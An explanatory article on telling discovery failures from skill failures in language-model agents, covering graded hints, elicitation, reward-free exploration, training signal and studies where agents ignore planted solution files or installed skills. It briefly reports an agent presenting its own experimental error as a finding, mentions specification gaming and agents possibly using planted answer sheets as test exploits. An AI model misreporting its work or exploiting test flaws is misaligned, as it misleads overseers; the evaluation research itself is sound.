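# Discovery failures and skill failures in language-model agents: what hints and reward-free exploration reveal

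## What does a failed run say about what an agent can do?

A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task in steps. At each step the model writes text, which may include a request to use a tool, such as running a command, opening a file or searching for a phrase. A program around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model can draw on at its next step. This repeats until the model declares the task finished or runs out of budget, which may be measured in steps, text or money. Researchers call the program a scaffold, or sometimes a harness. It runs the loop and supplies the model's instructions, its tools and any memory that lasts from one step to the next.

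When an agent fails a task, it may have been unable to do the work, or it may have been able to but never found, or never tried, a tool or method that would have worked. The usual way of scoring agents does not separate these cases.

Agents are usually tested on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether a finished run succeeded. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) describes one with a fairly typical loop. The agent receives a user's request, such as deleting old documents to free up space, and a list of the apps and services it can act on. It picks an action, receives a report of what happened, and repeats this until it signals that it has finished or reaches 50 steps. Another language model then checks the record of the run against a handful of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the agent checked for backups before deleting anything, and the run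 passes only if it meets all of them. The request leaves out some of what the agent needs to know, so the agent has to look around for it. The best of 16 models passed 48.3% of the 205 scenarios.

Under such a rule, an agent that never looks at the backups fails, and so does one that sees that a file has no copy and deletes it anyway. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also report the average share of criteria that each model met. This is a finer measure, but it still covers only the results and not how the agent reached them. The same is true of pass@k, another common measure, which is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds.

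Scores also depend on both the model and the scaffold. On ShellBench, a benchmark of personal errands, Meta's model Muse Wonder Full succeeded on 56% of attempts in the scaffold Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. The choice of model generally mattered more than the choice of scaffold, but it would be odd to attribute this drop of about a third to a loss of skill in the model.

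### An invented example

Suppose a shop keeps its sales in a small database, and an agent has to say how many different customers bought something in March. The agent has one tool, which sends commands to the database and returns the output. Its instructions mention two commands, `find` and `count`. A third, `merge`, combines records that list the same customer under different spellings, but it is described only on a help page, which the agent can open by typing `help`. The agent runs `count` on the March records, gets 412, and submits 412. The right answer is 371, because 41 of the records are duplicates. The run scores zero, having used two of its thirty allowed steps.

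If the agent could have used `merge` correctly, this was a *discovery failure*, a failed run in which the agent never found, or never tried, a route it could have carried out. The agent might instead open the help page and call `merge`, but match customers by town, which combines different people into one record. If it then submits 96 after several attempts at a repair, the run is an *execution failure*, because the agent took a workable route and could not carry it out. The benchmark gives both answers, 412 and 96, a score of zero.

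Finding a route has two parts, and it helps to have a word for each. *Encounter* is the moment when the needed tool, file or fact enters the agent's context, which in the shop happens when the database returns the text of the help page. *Uptake* is the agent acting on what it has encountered, here by calling `merge`. An agent could open the help page, have the line about `merge` in its context, and go straight back to `count`. It would then have encountered the command without taking it up, and the run would still be a discovery failure, because the agent never tried the route. (Some papers use "discovery" for the encounter alone. On that usage an agent can discover nearly everything and use almost none of it.)

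A *hint* is information that the evaluator adds to the task to narrow the search for a route. *Graded hints* are a series of hints ordered by how much they reveal. For the shop, the series might be "the database has a command for this sort of problem", "read the help page", "use `merge`", and finally the whole command with every argument filled in. Suppose the agent that answered 412 is told to read the help page and now answers 371. It seems that the agent could use `merge` all along and that this ability was a *latent capability*, one that a model has but does not show under the original test. If the evaluator had supplied the whole command, a correct answer would be much weaker evidence of this ability, since the agent would only have had to copy the command.

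Hints are one form of *elicitation*, which is any effort to make a model show the most it can do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines elicitation as a procedure for setting an upper bound on how well a model might perform a task once people are using it. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines such experiments more loosely, as ones that "unlock or enhance" a model's latent abilities after training. Unlocking an ability reveals what was already there, while enhancing it adds something new, and a higher score alone can't distinguish the two.

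The definition of a discovery failure is hard to apply because "a route that it could have carried out" is a claim about a run that did not take place. The transcript of the run that ended in 412 shows that the agent never opened the help page, but not what it would have done with `merge`. It might well have matched customers by town. Calling the agent capable but incurious on the basis of the transcript goes beyond the evidence, as does calling it incapable on the basis of the zero. Finding out whether it was capable requires another run under changed conditions.

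### Three meanings of "reward-free"

Two of the methods for changing those conditions carry the label "reward-free", and the label has a third, older use that invites confusion.

The older use comes from the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to behave in ways that earn more of a numerical reward. Theorists study a learner that first explores an environment without any reward and records which actions lead where. Someone then specifies a reward, and the learner has to work out good behaviour from its records. Theorists ask how much the learner must explore to be able to do this for any reward chosen later.

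For a language-model agent, *reward-free exploration* is a phase before a test in which the agent investigates an environment without a task or a score. In the shop, the agent would get some time with the database before anyone asked about March. It might type `help`, read about `merge`, try the command on a few records and write itself a note. This two-stage plan resembles the theorists' plan but lacks its guarantees. The agent carries forward some text in its context or in a file, and nobody has shown that the text covers every question that might follow.

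*Reward-free elicitation* is a broader term for bringing out ability without a reward signal at test time, whether through hints, prompts or an exploration phase. AISI lists several techniques that need no further training, including prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, and choosing the best of several candidate answers. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. "Reward-free" describes only the evaluator's procedure, and the model may well have had extensive reinforcement learning beforehand.

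AISI's list also mixes two kinds of help. Internet access gives the agent new ways to act on its surroundings, whereas a prompt that suggests breaking up the task does not. The philosophical and technical work behind the distinction between discovery and skill failures covers this difference at length.

### Competence, trying and reach

A person can fail at something and still be able to do it. Linguists and psychologists separate *competence*, the underlying ability, from *performance*, what somebody does on a particular occasion. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, credit the distinction to Noam Chomsky's 1965 work on language and apply it to machine learning. In their running example, Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He will make mistakes in a badly lit room, but he has not lost the ability. Likewise,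 a model's scores on many tasks go up when the prompt includes a few worked examples or asks for step-by-step reasoning. Harding and Sharadin take the natural view that the capability stayed the same while the method of eliciting it improved.

Harding and Sharadin argue that doing a task reliably under some conditions isn't enough for a model to count as able to do it, though they suspect that most practitioners assume something like that standard. Suppose we tell a model to output 57 whatever the question is, then ask for the sum of 23 and 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but nobody would count that as addition, because the answer is right only by coincidence.

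Harding and Sharadin's own proposal is conditional. In what they describe as a crude version, a model has a capability to do X exactly when it "would reliably succeed at doing X if it 'tried'". The word "reliably" excludes lucky guesses. They put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not assume that a language model is an agent in the philosopher's sense, with intentions of its own.

In the shop example, the conditional account's verdict depends on what X is. If X is answering questions like the one about March, the agent tried and got it wrong, and it would lack the capability if it kept getting such questions wrong. But the agent never tried to collapse duplicate records with `merge`, so its failure is not evidence about whether it can do that. The two verdicts are consistent because these are separate abilities. Looking for documentation is also a skill, and a shopkeeper who plans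 to leave the agent alone with the database has every reason to treat the 412 as plain inability. The verdict about `merge` matters to people who want to know what the agent could do with a knowledgeable person's help.

A second line of work considers what a system's surroundings allow it to do. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) classifies an AI system's capabilities by its *affordances*, the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world. *Absolute capabilities* are everything the system could do given any possible affordances. *Contextual capabilities* are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. If a system knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection, browsing is an absolute capability but not a contextual one. *Reachable capabilities* fall between the two, and include contextual capabilities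 plus anything the system could do with affordances it could obtain from its current situation. In the paper's example, a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web has addition as a reachable capability, because it could find a calculator online.

The agent in the shop is in much the same position as the model without its calculator. It does not start with the name of the command it needs, but it can find the name in one step, so the correct count is within its reach (again assuming it could handle `merge`). If the evaluator had switched `merge` off, the agent's ability to use it would have been absolute only, and it would be unfair to blame the agent for failing to discover it.

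Reach concerns what a system could do. Whether it does so depends on what Sharkey and colleagues call its *propensities*, its tendencies to express one behaviour over another. Their example is a model that refuses to write harmful text even though it can, as users show by tricking it into complying. An agent that seldom opens help pages also has a propensity. Propensities make transcripts harder to interpret, because an agent that doesn't take a workable route may have overlooked it or may have become reluctant to take it through training. Redwood Research acknowledges that it has no precise way to distinguish skills from propensities.

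The two accounts differ on what a hint changes. Harding and Sharadin take a language model to be its core function, which takes a list of text fragments and scores every possible next fragment. Prompts, tools and the rest of the scaffold are background conditions, like the lighting in Kevin's room. Sharkey and colleagues evaluate systems, and they count the prompts a developer places before the user's as part of the system. They describe a model that cannot carry out cyberattacks, whose developer adds documentation for attack software to those prompts. The resulting system may have dangerous abilities that the model alone lacked.

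The shop's help page raises the same question, with lower stakes. If someone pastes the page into the agent's standing instructions, then on one account the same model is working under better conditions, and on the other there is a new system that needs a new test. Harding and Sharadin concede that their boundary is largely a convention, and that an elaborate enough scaffold makes for a new model. The disagreement is therefore less deep than it looks, but it has a practical consequence. A claim that "the agent can do this" is incomplete unless it specifies the model, the scaffold and the information the model was given.

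### Ideas that agents never test

This puzzle also arises with the strongest current models. The research group Epoch AI tests leading models on tasks from its own office and grades them by the standard it applies to its staff. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the strongest from Anthropic and OpenAI, met that standard. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. An agent that settles for its first attempt behaves much like the one that submitted 412. But a lack of skill could also explain the finding, since a model might stay with a familiar idea because it could not have made a better one work.

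In an earlier round of the same tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mistook a fault in its own experiment for a lack of ability in the models it was studying (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other language models, and it set their token budget, the amount of text they could produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do.

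A clearer example of an untried route comes from *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a LessWrong forum post about a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Anthropic's model Fable broke the record with progressive resizing, which means training on small images early on. Two other models improved on their baseline by about 23%, mostly by cutting the number of passes through the training images from 10.5 to between 9 and 9.75. Both had considered progressive resizing, and one, a version of Anthropic's Opus, had listed it as a candidate speedup in its first run, but neither tried it. That meets one of the two conditions for a discovery failure. The other is that the models could have made the idea work, and to find out whether they could, someone would have to tell them to try it.

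## How can a capable agent score close to zero?

An agent's success rate depends on a product, and a product is small whenever either factor is small. Write *d* for the probability that the agent finds a particular route and tries it, and *e* for the probability that it succeeds once it is on that route. The agent might also succeed some other way, with probability *o*. Its success rate *s* is then

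*s* = *d* × *e* + *o*

In the shop, *d* is the chance that the agent learns about `merge` and calls it, and *e* is the chance that it goes on to give the right count. An agent that ignored `merge` and spotted the 41 duplicates by reading through the records would add to *o*. (One can cut the product more finely. *d* is itself the chance of encounter times the chance of uptake, and research on agents that build their own tools uses three factors.)

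Suppose two agents have no other way to succeed, so *o* is zero. Agent A rarely finds the route but is good at carrying it out, while agent B often finds it but is bad at carrying it out.

| | Finds and tries the route (*d*) | Succeeds once on it (*e*) | Success rate | pass@10 | Success rate if a hint always reveals the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 2% | 90% | 1.8% | 17% | 90% |
| Agent B | 90% | 2% | 1.8% | 17% | 2% |

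The chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.982¹⁰, or about 83%, so pass@10 is about 17%. A hundred attempts don't distinguish the agents either, because both then reach 84%. If attempts are independent, pass@k depends only on *s* for any given *k*, and *s* is the same for both agents. The hint distinguishes them because it changes *d* but not *e*.

A hint might not raise Agent A's score to exactly 90%. That figure comes from the 2% of runs in which the agent found the route unaided, and those runs may be unusual. The agent may already have been on the right track in them, in which case it would do worse than 90% when a hint gives it the route without that head start. A generous hint could also complete part of the task and raise *e*. Neither complication matters much when the gap is this wide, since a rise from 1.8% to even 50% would be enough to tell A from B.

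Real agents sometimes closely resemble A. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) tests whether agents can use search tools to work out which file or other item a person is referring to in conversation. In 70–92% of the stronger models' failures, the search had not turned up the right item. When it did turn up, these models picked it 87–91% of the time. Several agents found almost no new items after the first few tool calls.

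The split varies a lot between tasks, though. *Aegis* (2025) sorted the failed runs of three OpenAI models by cause, and failures to gather critical information made up only 27–30% of them. A count of failed runs alone gives no estimate of *e*, so the agents might have failed just as often even if they had found the missing information.

### The combination lock

The "combination lock" is a standard example in reinforcement-learning theory of a task that is trivial once the solution is known but almost impossible to solve by chance. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) describes it as a chain of states, each with a good action and a bad action. The good action moves the learner to the next state, and the bad one ends the run. The learner doesn't know which action is which, and it earns a reward only by taking the good action in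 the last state.

Suppose the lock has ten steps, each with four possible actions, only one of which is right. Random play opens the lock with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about once in a million tries. Pressing the buttons takes no skill, so *e* is 1 and all the difficulty is in *d*. Revealing one correct action leaves nine to guess and makes success four times more likely. Revealing five makes success about a thousand times more likely, raising its probability to 1 in 1,024.

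With graded hints, the score can therefore stay at zero through several hints and then rise sharply, even though each hint multiplies the chance of success by the same factor. An evaluator who reveals five of the ten steps in the combination and runs 100 attempts has only a 9% chance of seeing any successes. With eight steps revealed, 100 attempts should produce about six successes on average.

Long tasks are hard for language models, as they are for an agent pressing buttons at random, because the chance of getting every step right shrinks with each added step. *E3-TIR* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, calculates that an agent with a 50% chance of making the right tool call at each of ten steps gets through all ten about 0.1% of the time. At 90% per step, the chance is 35% for ten steps and 0.5% for fifty. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that any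 mistake ends the attempt. Agents can often read an error message and try again, so the calculation is too pessimistic for tasks that allow recovery.

If the learner remembers its earlier runs and can see how far it got in each, every failed run rules out one action at one step of the lock. With at most three wrong actions at each of ten steps, it fails at most 30 times and opens the lock by the 31st run. Foster and Rakhlin give the general version, in which learners that adapt their exploration to what they have seen need a number of runs that grows only polynomially with the length of the chain, whereas random exploration needs exponentially many. The attempts behind a pass@k score usually start with no memory of earlier ones, so an agent that would open the lock within 31 runs with memory could easily fail a thousand times without it.

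### Exploring before there is a goal

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) formalized the version of reward-free exploration that theorists study. The learner first explores in episodes of *H* steps each, without a reward. It is then given a reward, which may be chosen to make the task as hard as possible, and can no longer interact with the environment. From what it has already seen, it must compute a policy (a rule for choosing actions) whose expected reward is within a margin ε of the best achievable.

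For each state and time step, their algorithm creates a reward given only for being in that state at that step, then uses an existing reinforcement-learning method to learn how to get there. It pools the resulting policies, runs them to collect data, and estimates from the counts how likely each action is to lead to each state. Given a new reward, it can then compute a plan from these estimates.

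The algorithm can neglect states that no policy is likely to reach, because they hardly affect any policy's expected reward. Jin and colleagues judge how hard a state is to reach by the *best* policy for reaching it. The algorithm must therefore cover the end of the combination lock, even if a random player fails to get there, because someone who knows the combination gets there every time. An evaluator who wants to know what an agent could do with a little guidance needs much the same standard.

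The main result is a bound on the number of exploration episodes. Leaving out logarithmic factors and smaller terms, the algorithm needs at most about

*H*⁵*S*²*A* / ε²

episodes, where *S* is the number of states and *A* is now the number of actions. Halving the margin ε quadruples the cost. Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can manage with fewer than about *H*²*S*²*A* / ε². A learner that knows its reward in advance needs only about *H*²*SA* / ε², so the price of preparing for every possible goal is an extra factor of *S*. Later algorithms, which *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) surveys, bring down the power of *H* a good deal but keep the *S*².

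We can't usefully calculate how long a language-model agent should explore before a test, because *S* is too large. The theory assumes a list of states that the learner can visit repeatedly. The state of a computer includes the contents of its files, and just a hundred yes-or-no facts about them give 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends the method to environments where the learner can use a linear model to generalise between states, but it is not obvious what such a model of a command line would be.

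The guarantee also depends on the algorithm's exact counts, which a language model's notes don't supply. The lower bound doesn't apply to language models either, because it concerns a learner with no idea where its actions lead, and a language model can guess what `help` does before typing it. Foster and Rakhlin expect exploration to remain a fundamental capability as AI systems build on pre-trained models, but think it may take a quite different form from the one theorists have studied. For now, how much a language-model agent gains from exploring first is an empirical question.

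### Why training may not find the route either

If a rarely used route leads to success, further training that rewards success should make the route more common. But the agent has to succeed some of the time for there to be anything to reward.

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method for language models, the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and a checker scores each one, say 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each attempt's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average, normally divided by the group's standard deviation (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. If every attempt fails, the average is zero and so is every advantage, so the model learns nothing from the group about how to solve the problem.

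If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and trains on groups of eight attempts, the chance that a group contains a success is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%. The other 99.2% of groups give no signal. Agents A and B each succeed 1.8% of the time, so about 13.5% of each agent's groups would contain a success, and training would get no more signal from the capable agent than from the incapable one.

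Developers have ways of coping with this, but they require more attempts. *DAPO* (2025) keeps drawing new problems and discards those where every attempt got the same score. This speeds up training, but *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that it mostly discards the hard problems, and gives them extra attempts instead. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), a model with success probability *p* needs on average 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1 attempts to produce at least one success and one failure. This is 3 attempts when *p* is one half, 1,000 when *p* is one in a thousand, and about a million for the combination lock. Even a thousand attempts is a lot for one problem when each attempt involves dozens of tool calls.

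Problems on which every attempt fails, leaving no training signal, are common in practice. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the hard problems within 16 attempts, though training with the start of the solution revealed made many of the others learnable. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which all attempts failed and the model's relative performance at different points in training. This correlation is hard to interpret, because a weaker model will fail every attempt on more problems whether or not the missing signal is holding it back.

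Training can also make an agent take a route less often. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) used GRPO to train an agent that could either answer questions about an image directly or use visual tools first. The agent used tools about 20% of the time early in training but only about 2% by step 80, while its accuracy rose to 59.2%. In terms of the formula, *o* grew while *d* shrank. This was acceptable for those questions, but an agent with this habit might well not use its tools on a later task that needed them. A low score on that task would be weak evidence that it couldn't use them.

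An agent may still learn to take a route it has neglected. The zero signal applies to one problem at a time, so an agent that learned to read help pages on easier problems might start reading them on this one.

### Telling the two apart from behaviour

A hint distinguishes a discovery failure from a skill failure, but the evaluator has to design the hint and run the task again. It would be more convenient to tell them apart from the agent's original run.

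In *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025) compare three numbers: the agent's actual return, the best return possible given only what the agent has seen so far, and the best return possible with complete knowledge. The difference between the last two is the *exploration gap*, the reward the agent can't reach because it lacks information. The difference between the first two is the *exploitation gap*, the reward it failed to earn with the information it had. The two gaps add up to all the reward the agent missed.

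In the worked example, the maximum score is 15. An agent collects 9, the most anyone could collect from what it has seen, so all 6 missing points are exploration gap. In the next episode it tries an unfamiliar path and collects only 3. It has got worse by the usual measure, but it has now seen enough to earn 12, so the exploration gap has halved to 3 and the other 9 missing points are exploitation gap.

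Grams and colleagues placed eleven models in mazes and in grids of rooms containing balls worth 1 to 10 points, and told them to explore and gather information. Each agent could collect up to three balls per episode and kept a record of earlier episodes. On the grids of rooms, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a higher average return than OpenAI's o1-mini, at 13.1 against 11.8, but o1-mini had seen enough to earn 19.4 and Claude only enough to earn 15.0. A randomly moving agent collected just 3.1, but both it and GPT-4o had seen enough to earn 14.2. Only three of the eleven models ended with a smaller exploration gap than random movement. The others kept returning to places they had already seen, particularly around the first good balls they had found.

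These models are from 2024, so their scores are mostly of historical interest. A more lasting limitation is that the method requires calculating the perfect player's return. In a small world without randomness, a computer can do this by solving a routing problem. For most office or programming tasks, nobody knows how to calculate it, and the measurements became unreliable when Grams and colleagues substituted a language model for the perfect player.

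The exploitation gap also does not measure inability, because the agents were told to explore and some gave up points to do so. Testing how well an agent can use information requires asking it to do so. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2026) does this with tasks that involve choosing among options with uncertain payoffs. It tests exploring and exploiting separately, and finds that reasoning models are the most promising at exploiting, though they are often too slow or expensive to be practical.

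Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, look for moves that no sensible strategy would include, so they don't need a perfect player to compare agents with. Their agents move around a grid map with hidden subtasks. Some subtasks must be completed before others, and the agent learns about a subtask only by stepping on its square. The subtasks have meaningless names, such as D7UX, so that the agent can't guess the order from general knowledge. The agent wins by completing a final goal within a limited number of moves.

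How Park and colleagues classify a wasted move depends on what the agent could usefully have been doing:

- If no subtask it has found is ready to complete, it ought to be exploring, and a wasted move is an exploration error.
- If the goal is ready, or if it has seen the whole map and some subtask is ready, it ought to be using what it knows, and a wasted move is an exploitation error.
- If a subtask other than the goal is ready and there are still unseen squares, either would be reasonable, and a wasted move counts as both kinds of error.

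A move counts as an error if it brings the agent no closer to any useful destination. This rule alone would let an agent pace between two destinations forever, since each step takes it nearer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore use a "stale score", which counts the loops the agent has closed since it last made progress, plus any visits to the same square after the second and any crossings between the same two squares after the second. When there are several useful destinations, a move that raises this score is also an error. Allowing two visits and two crossings lets the agent walk into a dead end and back out without penalty.

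Across 13 models, the logarithm of the exploration error rate accounted for nearly all of the variation in success (R² = 0.947), while the logarithm of the exploitation error rate accounted for almost none (R² = 0.006). The design of the task produces some of this difference, because an agent can't complete subtasks it hasn't found, and one that finds very little has few chances to misuse what it knows.

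Park and colleagues describe a case I find more interesting, in which the errors have a different cause from the one their name suggests.

The memory experiment gave GPT-4.1 a running summary of the squares it had visited, the reachable squares it had not, and the subtasks that were ready. Everything in the summary had already appeared in the agent's context. Success rose from 63.0% to 92.6%, and the exploration error rate fell from 0.297 to 0.053. Much of the agent's apparent reluctance to explore was evidently trouble keeping track of where it had been. Its failed runs could still be discovery failures, but the agent also lacked bookkeeping skill.

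On four handmade maps about cooking pasta, meaningful names raised GPT-4.1's success from 15% to 45%, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed at 25% and made more exploration errors than it had without them. Park and colleagues caution that the error rates depend on the path each agent happens to take, so the rates are better suited to describing behaviour than to ranking models. They also can't show whether an agent would have completed a subtask it never reached.

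Agents can also go wrong by exploring too much. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a fixed budget of noisy measurements in a simulated laboratory, which they could spend on new candidates or on re-testing promising ones. One model, on an artificial set of candidates, trusted single readings that may have been lucky. Three others ran short of new candidates that seemed worth trying and spent most of the budget on re-testing. These three re-tested less when Karim and Keon gave them a list of untried candidates, and two of them made much better final picks on real protein data.

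## Do agents use the tools and information they come across?

An agent may find a useful tool and still not use it, as when the agent in the shop reads about `merge` and goes back to `count`. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. For each task in three benchmarks, they planted a complete solution where the agent was likely to come across it.

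Terminal-Bench tasks are jobs on a Linux command line, SWE-Bench Verified tasks are real bug reports from open-source software, and AppWorld tasks are everyday errands in simulated apps, such as those for email, shopping and payments. In the first two benchmarks, the solution was a script called `solution.sh` in the folder where the agent started work. In AppWorld, an extra command provided the solution, and its help text included the words "returns the complete solution to this task".

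Engländer and colleagues report two rates alongside the success rate. *Discovery* is the share of runs in which a command's output puts the solution's name or description in the agent's context, which counts as an encounter in the sense used here. *Interaction* is the share in which the agent issues a command that mentions the solution, for instance to read or run it, and is a rough measure of uptake. The results for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, were as follows.

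| | Encountered the solution | Interacted with it | Success without a planted solution | Success with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2% | 37.1% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98.2% | 17.4% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| AppWorld | 97.5% | 0.5% | 40.5% | 43.1% |

Other models behaved similarly. GLM-4.7 encountered the AppWorld command in every run and called it in 0.3% of them. A version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning with extra training had the highest interaction rate on AppWorld, at 6.3%. These models date from 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

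The encounter rate on AppWorld is less impressive than it looks, because the instructions told the agent to run the help command before anything else. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b did not interact with the solution file in 54% of the runs in which it had seen the file's name, even though the instructions told it to investigate every file it found before starting the task.

Actual use may be even lower. On SWE-Bench, 17.4% of runs interacted with the solution, but success rose by only one percentage point. If those runs had been typical and had all succeeded, it would have risen by about nine points. Perhaps agents mostly opened the file on tasks they would have solved anyway. The measure may also overstate use, because it counts any command containing the file's name, even one that deletes the file.

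These are discovery failures only if the agent could have used the solution, which it usually could. When the task included an instruction to look for the file and run it, gpt-oss-120b did so in 95% of Terminal-Bench runs and succeeded in 81.7%.

### What makes an agent more likely to look

gpt-oss-120b has settings for how much it reasons before acting. On Terminal-Bench, interaction rose from 11% at the low setting to 37% at the high one. Agents that reasoned more also encountered the file more often, but this explains only part of the rise, since the share of encounters that led to interaction went from 18% to 46%. On AppWorld, interaction stayed at or near zero whatever the setting.

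Instructions also raised interaction on Terminal-Bench, from 23% with a basic prompt to 29% after telling the agent to explore first, and to 37% after also telling it to investigate every file. The figures in the table come from this last, most favourable prompt. It also gave the best single-attempt success on the ordinary benchmark, which had no planted solution, at 44.5% against 40.0%.

A better toolkit, by contrast, reduced interaction. Most agents in the study had only a command line. When Engländer and colleagues added a dedicated file-editing tool on SWE-Bench, success rose and interaction fell in all four combinations of model and scaffold. The editor cut interaction roughly in half in the scaffold SWE-agent, but in another, Terminus, one model's rate fell only from 21.5% to 19.0%. Engländer and colleagues conjecture that an agent with an editor goes straight to editing, whereas an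 agent without one has to look around first. When agents did turn to the solution, they did so at about the same point with the editor (median step 18) as without it (median step 15), so the tool seems to stop agents from looking rather than just delay them.

Training on a narrow set of tasks had a similar effect. Engländer and colleagues trained one version of Command A Reasoning on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader mix of command-line tasks, then tested both on AppWorld. With a single attempt, the narrowly trained version solved 44.2% of tasks, compared with 34.5% for the broadly trained one. With ten attempts, the broadly trained version was slightly ahead, at 69% to about 66%. It had also interacted with the planted solution at least once on 41.5% of tasks, compared with 26.9% for the narrowly trained version. Practice on AppWorld seems to have made the agent better at its usual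 approach but less likely to try others.

Engländer and colleagues also tried three kinds of training meant to make agents respond to what they found. One involved removing files partway through a task and then putting them back. None of the three made agents interact more with what they found.

### Is the agent avoiding the answer on purpose?

An agent may have a good reason to leave a file called `solution.sh` alone. Using it could be cheating, as it would be for a student who finds the answer sheet during an exam, and developers generally don't want models to exploit flaws in a test. If agents passed over the solutions for this reason, the 0.5% on AppWorld reflects restraint rather than inattention.

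Engländer and colleagues tested whether agents ignore solutions because they suspect a trap. For each run in which an agent encountered the solution but never used it, they had GLM-4.7 classify the agent's reasoning over the next three steps into one of five categories. GLM-4.7 never chose suspicion of a trap, and it chose a stated preference for solving the task independently in 0.2% to 4.9% of these runs, depending on the agent's model and the benchmark. In nearly all the others, the reasoning either did not mention the solution or mentioned it only in passing, for example in a list of available apps.

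None of the five descriptions was about cheating. A remark that using the file would break the rules should have been classified as one of the two kinds of deliberate rejection. Both kinds were rare, so such remarks must have been rare too. But training can give a model an aversion that never appears in its written reasoning, and reading transcripts would not detect it.

Renaming the file is a better test of whether agents avoid answer sheets, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. On Terminal-Bench, Engländer and colleagues put the solution in a file called `README.md`, a standard name for introductory notes, which agents open routinely. The interaction rate was 37.5%, almost exactly the rate for `solution.sh`. An agent that was avoiding answer sheets should have opened `README.md` much more often. Interrupting the agent at the first encounter to ask whether anything it had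 seen might be relevant raised interaction from 37% to 53%, though the question did not mention the file or give permission to use it.

Inattention is therefore the better explanation on Terminal-Bench. The case for it is weaker on AppWorld, which has the most striking result, because the renaming tests covered only the other two benchmarks and an AppWorld agent could hardly misread what the command was for. The instructions on all three benchmarks also told the agent to complete the task "all by yourself" without asking the user for help, and a model might take this to rule out using a ready-made answer too.

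### Skill files that stay closed

Skill files avoid this ambiguity, because developers install them for agents to use. In the format Anthropic introduced, a skill is a set of instructions for one kind of work, such as reading PDFs or designing a controller. The agent sees a list with the name and a short description of every installed skill, and opens the full file only if it judges the skill relevant. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) gave agents 82 tasks and the skills for each one, then added up to 1,000 irrelevant skills to the list.

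Three open-weight models opened an average of 73.6% of the relevant skills when the list contained no irrelevant ones. With 1,000 irrelevant skills in the list, they opened 27.4% of the relevant ones, and in about half of the runs they opened no skills at all. Even with the longest list, they opened an irrelevant skill in only about 7% of runs, so the drop was not due to picking the wrong files.

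Liu and colleagues then showed the same models the same list and asked them only to choose the skills that the task called for. The models chose 73.9% of the relevant skills, compared with 98.4% when the list contained no irrelevant ones. The irrelevant skills had made recognition somewhat worse, but the models could still pick out most of the relevant skills that they had not opened during the task.

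Agents miss relevant skills partly because the descriptions of other skills distract them. On a subset of ten tasks, agents facing 1,000 irrelevant skills opened 18.6% of the relevant ones. When Liu and colleagues replaced the irrelevant entries with meaningless placeholders of about the same length, this rose to 63.9%, so the length of the list was not the main problem. Telling the agent to consider skills before starting helped less, raising the rate to 44.6%. In one of these runs, GLM-5 wrote that it would load three named skills for a cruise control task, but it opened only one of them and failed the task.

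An agent can miss many relevant skills with little change in its success rate. On a smaller set of 37 tasks, the share of relevant skills that Claude Opus 4.6 opened fell from 81.3% to 30.9% as the list of skills grew, but its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts only fell from 64.9% to 62.2%. It evidently found other ways to do the work. The open-weight models were less able to do this, and their chance of success in three attempts fell from 51.6% to 38.6%. It returned to 51.6% when a separate step selected up to five skills beforehand and the agent saw only those. This is good evidence that the agents could do these tasks but had not opened the right files.

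### When better search is not enough

A list of every tool soon becomes too long for a model's context, so an agent has to search for tools before it can read their descriptions. In *SING*, Shi, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 7,471 tools and built a better way to search them. Ordinary search compares a request with each tool's description. A request for the distance between two national parks may return a map tool but miss the tool that turns place names into coordinates, which the calculation also needs. SING addresses this in advance by generating example requests for each tool, extracting the goals behind them, and linking tools that serve the same goals or work in sequence. The agent can search again whenever a new need comes up.

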